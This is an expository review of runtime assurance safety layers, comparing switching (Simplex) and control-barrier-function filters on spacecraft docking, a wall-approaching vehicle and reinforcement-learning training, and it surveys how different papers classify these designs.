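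The implicit switch's backup controller had a different destination from the primary controller, so every intervention pushed the deputy away from its approach and towards a parking orbit. The two switches therefore differed both in how they tested a command and in what they sent instead, and the effects of these two differences cannot be separated from the plots. The wall vehicle chattered with an explicit safe set, so chattering can occur without simulation.

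The five-second simulation is also too short to give the usual guarantee that the simulated path ends somewhere safe. In five seconds the thrusters can change the speed along an axis by only 0.42 metres per second, so from a fast approach the path does not come near a parking orbit. The filter checks only that no rule is broken within those five seconds. This does no harm when every permitted state is safe, but it would in the wall example. A vehicle two metres from the wall at speed 3 is certain to hit it, but after half a second of simulated braking it is still 0.625 metres away, so a check that short would miss the collision.

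With several rules, the explicit switch also needed a ranking, because two rules can fail at once and each has its own holding command. Dunlap and colleagues gave the distance-dependent limit priority. The barrier filters needed no ranking. Each published plot shows one run from one starting state, so the study shows that the filters work but does not measure how often they would fail or chatter from other starting states.

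### Where the computing time goes

Dunlap and colleagues averaged the computing time over 100 simulations and expressed it as a multiple of the fastest filter's.

| Safe set | Switching | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Implicit | 11.31 | 13.33 |

Solving the quadratic program and simulating the backup controller each added a nearly fixed amount of computation time. The quadratic program added 2.25 units with an explicit safe set and 2.02 with an implicit one. The simulation added 10.31 units to the switch and 10.08 to the barrier filter, so checking the safe set by simulation took about five times as long as optimising the command. The barrier filter took more than three times as long as the switch with an explicit set, but only 18 per cent longer with an implicit one.

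An engineer who rejects barrier filters for being slow should first check whether the switch has to simulate its backup controller. The delivery robot's switch does not need this simulation, but neither does a barrier filter with a formula for h.

These figures are relative computing times, so they do not show whether even the slowest filter was too slow for a spacecraft. They are also averages, and a certifier needs the worst case. The simulated path was short, and a longer one would widen the gap between explicit and implicit filters. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where processing power is scarce or a simulation has to run faster than real time. They recommend optimisation for physical tests and operations, if the computer is fast enough, because it interferes less and handles several rules better.

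### Why a trained controller may depend on its filter

A filter can also operate between a learned controller and the machine during training. In reinforcement learning, the network (the "agent") receives a reward after each command and adjusts itself to collect more. A filter lets the agent explore without breaking a rule, but it also changes what the agent learns.

Suppose an agent learns to drive the wall vehicle, earns a reward for getting close to the wall, and always requests full throttle. Behind a filter, the vehicle speeds up, brakes in time and ends next to the wall. The training data pair the agent's request for full throttle with the good result of the filter's full braking. The agent cannot learn to brake from these data, so if an engineer removes the filter, the vehicle hits the wall.

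Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, studied how often this happens, prompted by poor comparisons elsewhere. They repeated published experiments on safe reinforcement learning with the original code and found that some gave the new method easier starting conditions or more tuning than the methods it was compared with. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for these advantages.

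One study trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 settings, each of the ten with a different random seed. After training, every agent ran its task 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off, to check whether it had become dependent on the filter and did well only with it on.

They compared five ways of training:

- no filter;
- no filter, but a penalty when the agent breaks a rule;
- a filter, with the agent's own request recorded in the data;
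- a filter, with the agent's request recorded and a penalty whenever the filter intervenes;
- a filter, with the filter's command recorded in place of the agent's.

The experiments also used two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from commands that the current network has just chosen. Soft actor-critic (SAC) can also learn from commands from other sources, and it rewards the agent for trying varied commands.

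One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. This task used only an implicit switching filter, and nearly every agent learned it so well that the filter hardly ever had to act. These results are therefore weak evidence about either design. The docking tasks, in two and three dimensions, compare all four filters. The deputy starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from the chief and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second, in at most 1,000 one-second steps.

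### What the 880 agents showed

The table gives the PPO results for agents that trained behind a filter and received a penalty for each intervention. Each figure is an average over 1,000 runs. The rule-breaking steps are those in which the agent broke a speed rule when the filter was off.

| Task and filter during training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Rule-breaking steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
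| 2D, explicit switch | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| 2D, explicit barrier filter | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| 2D, implicit switch | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| 2D, implicit barrier filter | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| 3D, explicit switch | 94% | 93% | 1.0 |
| 3D, explicit barrier filter | 89% | 89% | 6.0 |
| 3D, implicit switch | 89% | 92% | 1.2 |
| 3D, implicit barrier filter | 3% | 0% | 78 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the explicit switch is the best filter to train with, since its agents did well and did not come to rely on it. The difference was large in two dimensions, where agents trained with the other three filters still docked in many runs without their filter but broke the speed rules for about 150 seconds per run. In three dimensions, the explicit switch, the explicit barrier filter and the implicit switch all produced agents that could fly without a filter.

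Agents trained without the penalty depended much more on the filter. In two dimensions, those trained behind the explicit barrier filter docked in 96 per cent of runs with it and 23 per cent without it. The run lengths suggest that the filter was in effect flying the approach at the speed limit while the agent tried to go faster. A deputy that starts 125 metres away and follows the speed limit exactly needs about 311 seconds to reach 20 metres. These agents took 327 steps on average, and the filter intervened in 288 of them. With the filter off, the same agents finished in 137 steps and broke a rule in 127 of them.

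Agents can depend on the filter even when their docking rate barely changes without it. Unpenalised agents trained with the explicit switch docked in 85 per cent of two-dimensional runs with the filter and 83 per cent without it, but without it they broke a speed rule in 155 of their 230 steps. They had learned to exceed the speed limit on the way and slow down just before docking.

The controller had to learn that last manoeuvre even with a filter in place. At 20 metres, the task's speed rule allows 0.241 metres per second, but the task counts anything above 0.2 as a crash. The deputy can therefore crash even when a filter enforces the rule perfectly.

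Hamilton and colleagues attribute the switch's advantage to exploration. A switch does not intervene until the last moment, so the agent sees more varied states, whereas a barrier filter turns the agent away from the limit early, which makes the data repetitive. The intervention counts fit this explanation. In two dimensions, agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for breaking rules broke a rule in about one step per run. With these agents, the explicit switch intervened about once per run and the explicit barrier filter 135 times. Nearly all the barrier filter's interventions therefore changed commands that would not have broken a rule in that step, because the barrier condition is stricter, as in the wall example with a small γ. These interventions left the docking rate almost unchanged.

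The size of the penalty may matter as much. Each intervention reduced the agent's reward by 0.001, while a successful docking added 1. After training with the penalty, the two-dimensional docking agents with barrier filters still drew about 200 interventions per run, for a total penalty of 0.2. A larger penalty might have made the agents rely less on the filters, but Hamilton and colleagues leave its effect to future work.

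Chance also had a large effect on the results. Each filter's group of agents had its own comparison set, trained with the same penalty but no filter. These sets should differ only by chance, yet in runs without a filter they docked 68, 69, 93 and 76 per cent of the time in two dimensions, and 89, 89, 79 and 80 per cent in three. The explicit switch's 89 per cent in two dimensions is within the range of those sets, and its 93 per cent in three dimensions is just above it. The switch's low number of rule-breaking steps in two dimensions is better evidence that it outperforms the other filters, but agents trained with a penalty for breaking rules and no filter had no more such steps.

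For this reason Hamilton and colleagues rank the reward above the filter. Training without a filter but with a penalty was consistently among the best methods. If the agent must stay safe during training, for instance because it learns on a real machine, they recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent each time the filter intervenes.

With PPO, recording the filter's command instead of the agent's gave the worst results. None of these agents learned to dock reliably, and the best setting had a success rate of 3 per cent. In the pendulum task, they kept the pendulum within its limits for only 65 of 200 steps without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the poor results to the filter's interventions, which they say kept the agents from exploring. PPO also requires the recorded commands to come from the current network, and here many did not. SAC does not require this, and its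 agents balanced the pendulum normally when the filter's commands were recorded.

The docking results for SAC are not informative, however, because its agents docked in at most 11 per cent of runs in any setting, with or without a filter. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward values, which had been chosen for PPO. Their conclusion that filters help PPO more than SAC is therefore based on comparing an algorithm that learned the docking task with one that did not.

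### A filter that prevented docking

In three dimensions, the implicit barrier filter stopped competent agents from docking. Agents trained with a penalty instead of a filter docked in 80 per cent of runs on their own, but in only 3 per cent when this filter was switched on. Agents trained behind the filter, shown in the last row of the table, docked in 3 per cent of runs with it and in none without it, which on its own looks like the worst case of dependence.

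The filter intervened in every step of every run. In the final tests with the filter on, agents that had trained behind it in three different ways all averaged 727.078 steps per run, and their average rewards agreed to four decimal places. Three differently trained networks would not fly the same path by chance, so the simplest explanation is that the command reaching the spacecraft did not depend on the network's output. This could happen if the quadratic program had no solution and the filter sent a fixed fallback command, or if there was a programming error. The SAC agents show the same pattern, averaging 740.239 steps in all three cases.

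An agent cannot learn from such a filter, because none of the agent's actions change the outcome. The result therefore applies to one faulty or infeasible filter, not to agents' dependence on filters in general. Hamilton and colleagues cite the failed training run as one reason they prefer explicit filters. However, the same design worked in two dimensions, where agents using it docked in 95 per cent of runs, so the case against implicit barrier filters is weaker than it appears from the table.

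### Both designs on one spacecraft

Later work from the same research group no longer treated the two designs as competing alternatives. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulate several deputy spacecraft inspecting a chief spacecraft. A barrier filter enforces rules about separation, speed, distance from the chief and pointing sensors at the Sun. It also keeps each deputy on a path that would avoid the other spacecraft for 500 seconds if its thrusters failed.

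A switch enforces the fuel limit. The limit is a total change in speed of 20 metres per second, and a deputy firing at full power on all three axes would use it up in 80 seconds. A barrier function for the remaining fuel would permit less and less thrust as the fuel ran down, until the filter could no longer command enough thrust to avoid a collision. The switch instead simulates the flight to a parking orbit and hands over to the backup controller when that flight would exceed the limit. It is latched, so the primary controller cannot take over again and use up the reserved fuel.

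In a simulation of 7,000 seconds, the deputy reached its parking orbit within the limit and used no more fuel. However, the parking orbit guarantees that the deputy stays separated from the chief, but not that it follows all the other rules. The 2021 docking paper had already sketched such a layered system, in which an unlatched filter acts first and a latched backup controller takes over if the filter fails or an operator wants to pause.

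The inspection study also shows where the barrier filter can run out of permitted commands. Dunlap and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations with five deputies, from varied starting states and with no commands from the primary controller. A single filter controlling all five deputies kept every rule in every run, but when each deputy had its own filter, the filters did so in only 90.95 per cent of runs. All the failures came from the rule that a deputy must not face the Sun when it points its sensor at another deputy. Each filter was designed on the assumption that its deputy could accelerate fully to obey this rule, but conflicting rules sometimes prevented that, and the other filters had no information about it. Without the rule, the separate filters succeeded in all 2,000 runs.

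Two thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.15 per cent. The primary controller sent nothing in these runs, so they did not test the filter against a controller that kept pushing towards danger. Only a few separate simulations, with an aggressive controller, tested that.

### Tests on hardware

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Air Force Research Laboratory implemented the combined design on hardware. The programme, STARS, used a barrier filter for most safety rules and a switch for those, such as the fuel limit, that do not suit a barrier function.

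Satellites are expensive to launch, so the programme used drones. A computer calculated how a satellite would move in orbit, and the drones flew a scaled-down version of that path indoors. The team first ran a neural network and its barrier filter on simulated data, then on measurements from the drones. In the second test, the network kept performing its inspection task and stayed within its safety rules despite disturbances. The drones supplied realistic measurement errors and delays but did not reproduce a spacecraft's thrusters or physics.

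The team also timed the software on commercial processors and on radiation-tolerant processors, which are usually slower. For the networks and most of the filter settings, the longest observed time was well below 2 milliseconds. The STARS paper by Hobbs and colleagues concludes that the software is fast enough to run at up to 10 commands a second, where 2 milliseconds is 2 per cent of the control period. The delivery robot's switch ran on a different task and computer, so comparing its timings with these would not show which design is faster. The results still count against the claim that a solver is too slow for small onboard computers.

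The timing result lacks a proven bound, and two other details weaken it as evidence for certification. It covers only "most" settings, so the filter took longer in some. The filter also solved its program faster when the network's commands were already safe, so timing it behind a well-trained network underestimates the worst case. To measure that, an engineer has to time the filter behind a controller that keeps issuing unsafe commands.

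Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested a filter on a platform that turns like a satellite. A person with a joystick stood in for the unverified controller, and the filter kept the platform's sensor out of a forbidden cone. These hardware tests show that the designs work on real machines, but none of them ran a switching filter and a barrier filter on the same task.

### What a fair comparison needs

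Other direct comparisons have similar gaps. The April 2026 review by Kim and colleagues gave a barrier filter and two switching filters the same backup manoeuvre, but measured how long the primary controller stayed in control, not how smooth the commands were. Wabersich and colleagues measured the total change to the commands on their pendulum, but their filters had safe sets of very different sizes. The tests of predictive filters with longer horizons measured chattering but compared only versions of one design.

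The software of Ravaioli and colleagues makes a better test possible. It builds all four filters in the docking study from the same list of rules, the same model of the machine and, where a filter needs one, the same backup controller. Their own simulation used only the explicit barrier filter. A tester would still have to check that both designs use the same model, because the software lets a switch predict the next state with a detailed external simulator, while the barrier conditions need a simpler model that the software can differentiate.

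Tuning matters as much as the safe set. The wall vehicle shows this because both designs ran with the same h, command rate (ten a second) and request for full throttle. A simple measure of chattering is the sum of all changes in the command during one second, once the vehicle has reached the wall.

| Layer | Change in command per second at the wall |
|---|---|
| Unlatched switch with full braking | 10 |
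| Switch that brakes and then parks | 0 |
| Discrete barrier condition, γ = 1 | 18.8 |
| Discrete barrier condition, γ = 0.5 | 13.6 |
| Discrete barrier condition, γ = 0.1 | dies out |

Which design chatters more depends on the settings. At γ = 1, the barrier filter chatters almost twice as much as the plain switch, but at γ = 0.1 it does not chatter at all. If the switch is allowed to park the vehicle, the two designs do not differ in the end. Since the smooth settings have drawbacks, a fair test would tune both designs equally and report how long the machine took to do its job as well as how much it chattered. It would also repeat the run from many starting states, since the unfiltered docking agents differed by up to 25 percentage points through chance alone.

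## How surveys classify the two designs

The four docking filters of Dunlap and colleagues each fall into a different cell of a two-by-two scheme, and the survey by Hobbs and colleagues uses the same scheme for the whole field. Other surveys classify the designs differently, and some use the same terms with different meanings, so a finding about "safety filters" in one paper may concern designs that another paper leaves out.

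### Two questions and four cells

Hobbs and colleagues classify a layer by how it recognises danger and by how it responds. It recognises danger with an explicit or an implicit safe set. It responds either by switching controllers (Simplex) or by sending the nearest command that satisfies a barrier condition, which they call active set invariance filtering. Their table of published applications includes these:

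| | Explicit safe set | Implicit safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | keeping a car in its lane | ground collision avoidance on the F-16 |
| Active set invariance filter | collision avoidance among small laboratory robots | balancing a Segway |

The same application can fall in more than one cell of their table. Lane keeping also appears under explicit filters, and the Segway appears under both kinds of safe set.

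The laboratory robots belong to the Robotarium, a test facility that runs code submitted over the internet. Its operators cannot verify every submitted program, so a barrier filter changes the commands just enough to prevent collisions. An explicit set is practical there because the planning model is simple and assumes each robot moves at whatever velocity it receives.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the response mostly determines how the machine behaves, and the type of safe set mostly determines whether the engineer has to prepare a large invariant set or a backup controller with its backup set. In their simulations of the wall vehicle, the two Simplex filters behaved almost identically, and so did the two barrier filters.

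The docking study does not fit this rule, because only one of its two switches chattered. The switches sent different backup commands, and the grid does not distinguish designs by backup command.

### What "explicit" and "implicit" do not mean

"Explicit" and "implicit" describe only how the computer checks a state at run time, not whether the design switches or filters. Looking the state up in a stored table counts as explicit, and so does evaluating a formula.

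Whether a safe set is explicit does not depend on how the engineer found it. The delivery robot's accepted cells came from computed trajectories, but its safe set is explicit because the robot only looks the cells up. The wall vehicle's formula also came from a trajectory, worked out by hand, of the vehicle braking fully until it stopped.

A runtime assurance layer can solve an optimisation problem and still be a switching design. In one Simplex example from Hobbs and colleagues, a spacecraft must keep its distance from another. An optimiser plans a route to a safe orbit, and the first command of that plan serves as the backup command. The layer still either passes the primary controller's command or replaces it entirely. Dunlap and colleagues' label for minimally invasive filters, "optimisation-based", therefore refers to choosing the safe command closest to the desired one, not to containing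 a solver.

Hobbs and colleagues also treat the explicit method as a special case of the implicit one, in which the simulated path is a single point. Designers can work anywhere between the two, doing more work beforehand to reduce computing while the vehicle moves. For example, suppose the vehicle's backup set contains every state with h ≥ 0 and a speed of at most 1, instead of only the states in which it has stopped or is backing away. Within 1.75 metres of the wall, 0.9 seconds of simulated braking then covers the whole safe set, compared with 1.9 seconds for the smaller backup set.

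### Gradients, latches and the purpose of the backup

First-order methods use derivatives, and zero-order methods do not. Hobbs and colleagues say that zero-order methods are typically, but not always, associated with Simplex, and first-order methods with barrier filters.

Either design can be built with or without derivatives. The barrier-based Simplex of Damare and colleagues switches, but it uses derivatives of its certificate. A minimally invasive filter can do without derivatives by trying a list of commands on the model and sending the permitted one nearest to the request. For the vehicle at 1.3 seconds, with commands in steps of 0.1, −0.5 fails the next-state test and −0.6 passes, so such a filter would send −0.6.

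One machine can have both latched and unlatched layers, so a single label may not describe it. In the layered system that Dunlap and colleagues sketched for spacecraft docking, the unlatched layer can be any of the four kinds. The system also has a latched backup controller and, behind that, another latched layer meant to prevent the loss of the whole spacecraft.

Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish recovery controllers from reversionary controllers. A recovery controller only gets the machine out of danger, then returns control. A reversionary controller takes over the rest of the task, usually with lower performance. The F-16's pull-up is a recovery, since nobody could complete a mission with it. The delivery robot's backup could probably finish a delivery because it follows the same path, but the layer uses it only for recovery. Unlike the two-by-two grid, this distinction shows what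 happens to the task after an intervention.

Hobbs et al. and Wabersich et al. both mention reference governors as related but don't include them among the designs they compare. A reference governor changes the target the controller receives instead of the command it sends. For the wall vehicle, it might replace "drive to the wall" with a series of nearer stopping points. This works only if the engineer knows how the controller will respond to each target, which is hard to establish for a learned controller.

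### One ideal filter and its approximations

Wabersich and colleagues start from a single optimisation problem. The ideal filter chooses the whole future command signal u(t) to

minimise ∫ ‖u(t) − u_des(t)‖ dt from now to infinity,

while the machine obeys its model, its actuator limits and every state constraint for ever. They give three reasons why this is rarely practical. The filter does not know the primary controller's future commands. For some starting states no safe signal exists. And the total may be infinite for every safe signal, so that the problem cannot rank them.

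The vehicle with a constant request for full throttle has this last problem. It can never follow the request for long, so the total change is infinite for every safe signal. If only the first ten seconds count and the vehicle must still be able to stop before the wall at the end, the ideal filter, starting from rest 1.75 metres from the wall, would reverse at full power for 3.2 seconds and then give full throttle. After ten seconds the vehicle would be 6.1 metres from the wall, approaching it at 3.5 metres per second. The total change would be 6.5, compared with about 10 for the switch and the barrier filter, which both bring the vehicle to the wall.

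Wabersich and colleagues then present a simple switching filter, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, control barrier functions and predictive control as approximations of the ideal. Readers can then compare the methods by the total change they make to the commands over time, and see how each simplifies the ideal to be practical. The barrier filter, for example, minimises only the change at the present instant. But total change measures how closely a filter follows the requested commands, which can differ from how well it does the job, as the reversing vehicle shows.

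The list also mixes methods for finding a safe set with kinds of intervention. Reachability is a way to find a large safe set, and the filter that Wabersich and colleagues build from it switches controllers. Despite their separate headings, the first two entries both replace the command, while the other two adjust it.

### Separating the fallback from the monitor

*The Safety Filter*, a 2024 review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac, divides every layer into a monitor, which checks whether a command is acceptable; a fallback, which is the controller that can keep the machine safe; and an intervention, which determines what the layer sends. Unlike the grid of Hobbs and colleagues, the review treats the fallback as a separate choice.

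In these terms, the two switches in the docking study had the same intervention but differed in both monitor and fallback.

The three-part division fits a barrier filter less well, because a filter with an explicit safe set may have a fallback that appears only in its proof and is not implemented on the machine.

Krasowski and colleagues survey reinforcement learning with safety guarantees and divide the methods into those that replace an unsafe action, those that project it onto the permitted actions, and those that mask it so that the agent cannot choose it. Suppose the wall vehicle's network chooses among full braking, coasting and full throttle, and prefers throttle. At 2.3 seconds in the switching filter's run, throttle fails the next-state test and the other two commands pass.

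- Replacement with the backup command sends full braking.
- Projection sends coasting, the nearest permitted command.
- Masking removes throttle from the list and lets the network choose between the other two.

The three methods differ in whether the final action is determined by the backup's design, a distance measure, or the network itself. Masking also has to work inside the controller, before it chooses an action, so it could not protect a vehicle with a human driver or one whose controller outputs only its final command. This classification does not specify how a method determines which actions are safe, which is what the terms "explicit" and "implicit" describe.

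### When "safety filter" covers only one design

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) divides runtime assurance into safety filters, blending, reachability-based methods and Simplex. It uses "safety filter" only for optimisation with a control barrier function. But Hobbs and colleagues call their basic switching algorithm the Region-Based Simplex Filter, and Wabersich and colleagues use the term "switching safety filter".

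The result is an apparent contradiction about chattering. Wabersich and colleagues find that their switching safety filter chatters, so they turn to barrier functions for a smooth command. Jäger and colleagues prefer a switch because safety filters chatter, but they are referring to filters that minimally change each command, the design that Wabersich and colleagues favour.

Kim and colleagues define a safety filter as any rule, built from a primary and a backup controller, that keeps the system within its constraints from a given set of starting states. This definition includes switches. It also includes a layer that always runs the backup controller, because the filter's output does not have to resemble the primary controller's command. Kim and colleagues measure that resemblance separately, by the set of states in which the filter is inactive.

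*Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the idea to conversation. In its example, an AI assistant changes its reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl. That is a modified action in the broad sense, but "the nearest permitted command" has no obvious meaning for sentences.

Other terms change meaning too:

| Meaning | Hobbs and colleagues | Wabersich and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Jäger and colleagues |
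|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that break no rule now | constraint set | state constraint set | safe set | safety set |
| States from which safety is proved | safe set | safe set | implicit safe set | safe region of attraction |
| Controller that protects the machine | backup controller | safety controller | backup policy | high-assurance controller |
| Does "safety filter" include a switch? | yes | yes | yes | no |

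A vehicle two metres from the wall at speed 3 is thus inside the "safe set" as Kim and colleagues define it, although a collision is certain. The term "baseline controller" is just as easy to misread. Much of the Simplex literature uses it for the verified backup, but Hobbs and colleagues list it among the names papers have used for the primary controller.

The four classes of Jäger and colleagues overlap as well. Their reachability-based layer predicts the states that the primary controller could reach and engages a verified fallback if any of them is dangerous, so it is also a switch. Their classes instead show how much computation the methods need, especially in the subdivisions of Simplex. "Analytical approximations" derive a switching condition beforehand that takes little computation to check, as Damare and colleagues do. "Static set approximations" store a fixed region, typically an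 ellipsoid. "Proofs-on-demand" verify while the machine runs, which permits more commands but may not finish in time. The methods of Maderbacher and colleagues and of Mehmood and colleagues are of this last kind.

### Four hard cases

Gatekeeper belongs with the implicit Simplex filters because at each step it sends either the primary controller's command or the backup's. Model predictive shielding belongs in the same category, but it tests only a switch after one step, while gatekeeper searches for the latest safe moment to switch. In the hallway test, only gatekeeper reached the goal. Kim and colleagues separate the methods by what each layer decides. Shielding makes a yes-or-no decision, gatekeeper chooses a switching time, and the backup barrier filter chooses a command.

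Gatekeeper is also hard to classify as latched or unlatched. Like a latched filter, it has memory, but it uses that memory to store the certified switching time, which is how much longer the primary controller may continue. Between searches, it subtracts one control period from that time at each step.

A blend can send the same command as a barrier filter for one request and a different command for another. One metre from the wall at speed 1, with γ = 1 and full throttle requested, the barrier filter sends −0.5, and so does a blend with 75 per cent of its weight on full braking. If the primary controller instead requests −0.6, which already satisfies the barrier condition, the barrier filter passes it unchanged, while the blend sends −0.9. The blend's weight depends only on the state, so the blend changes requests that need no correction. Jäger and colleagues give blending its own class,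 while Hobbs and colleagues mention it only as a remedy for chattering in switching designs. The separate class describes blending better, since a blend neither chooses between two commands nor computes the nearest permitted one.

A switch can send the same command as a minimally invasive filter if its backup command holds the state on the boundary. For the wall vehicle on the boundary, full braking is both the backup command and the only permitted command, which is why the barrier filter approaches the switch as γ grows. With a second actuator, the two designs can send different commands. Suppose the vehicle can also move sideways along the wall without changing its distance from it. If the primary controller requests full throttle and a sideways push, the switch replaces both with the backup's braking and no push, while the minimally invasive filter brakes and keeps the push. The difference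 between the designs may therefore not appear in experiments with one actuator.

A predictive filter that falls back on its stored plan changes category while it runs. When its solver succeeds, it sends the permitted command nearest to the requested one, which is projection in Krasowski and colleagues' terms. When the solver fails, it sends the next command in the plan, which is replacement. Jäger and colleagues place fallback on stored plans under Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues also introduce it there, but add that the idea also applies to other designs.

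The commands alone may not show whether the filter used the solver's result or its stored plan. In its run on the vehicle, the predictive filter sends −0.52 at 1.3 seconds, after which only full braking avoids the wall. At 1.4 seconds the solver would therefore return −1, which is also the command in the stored plan. The log would show the same number in both cases, but only the solver's command depends on the solver finishing in time.
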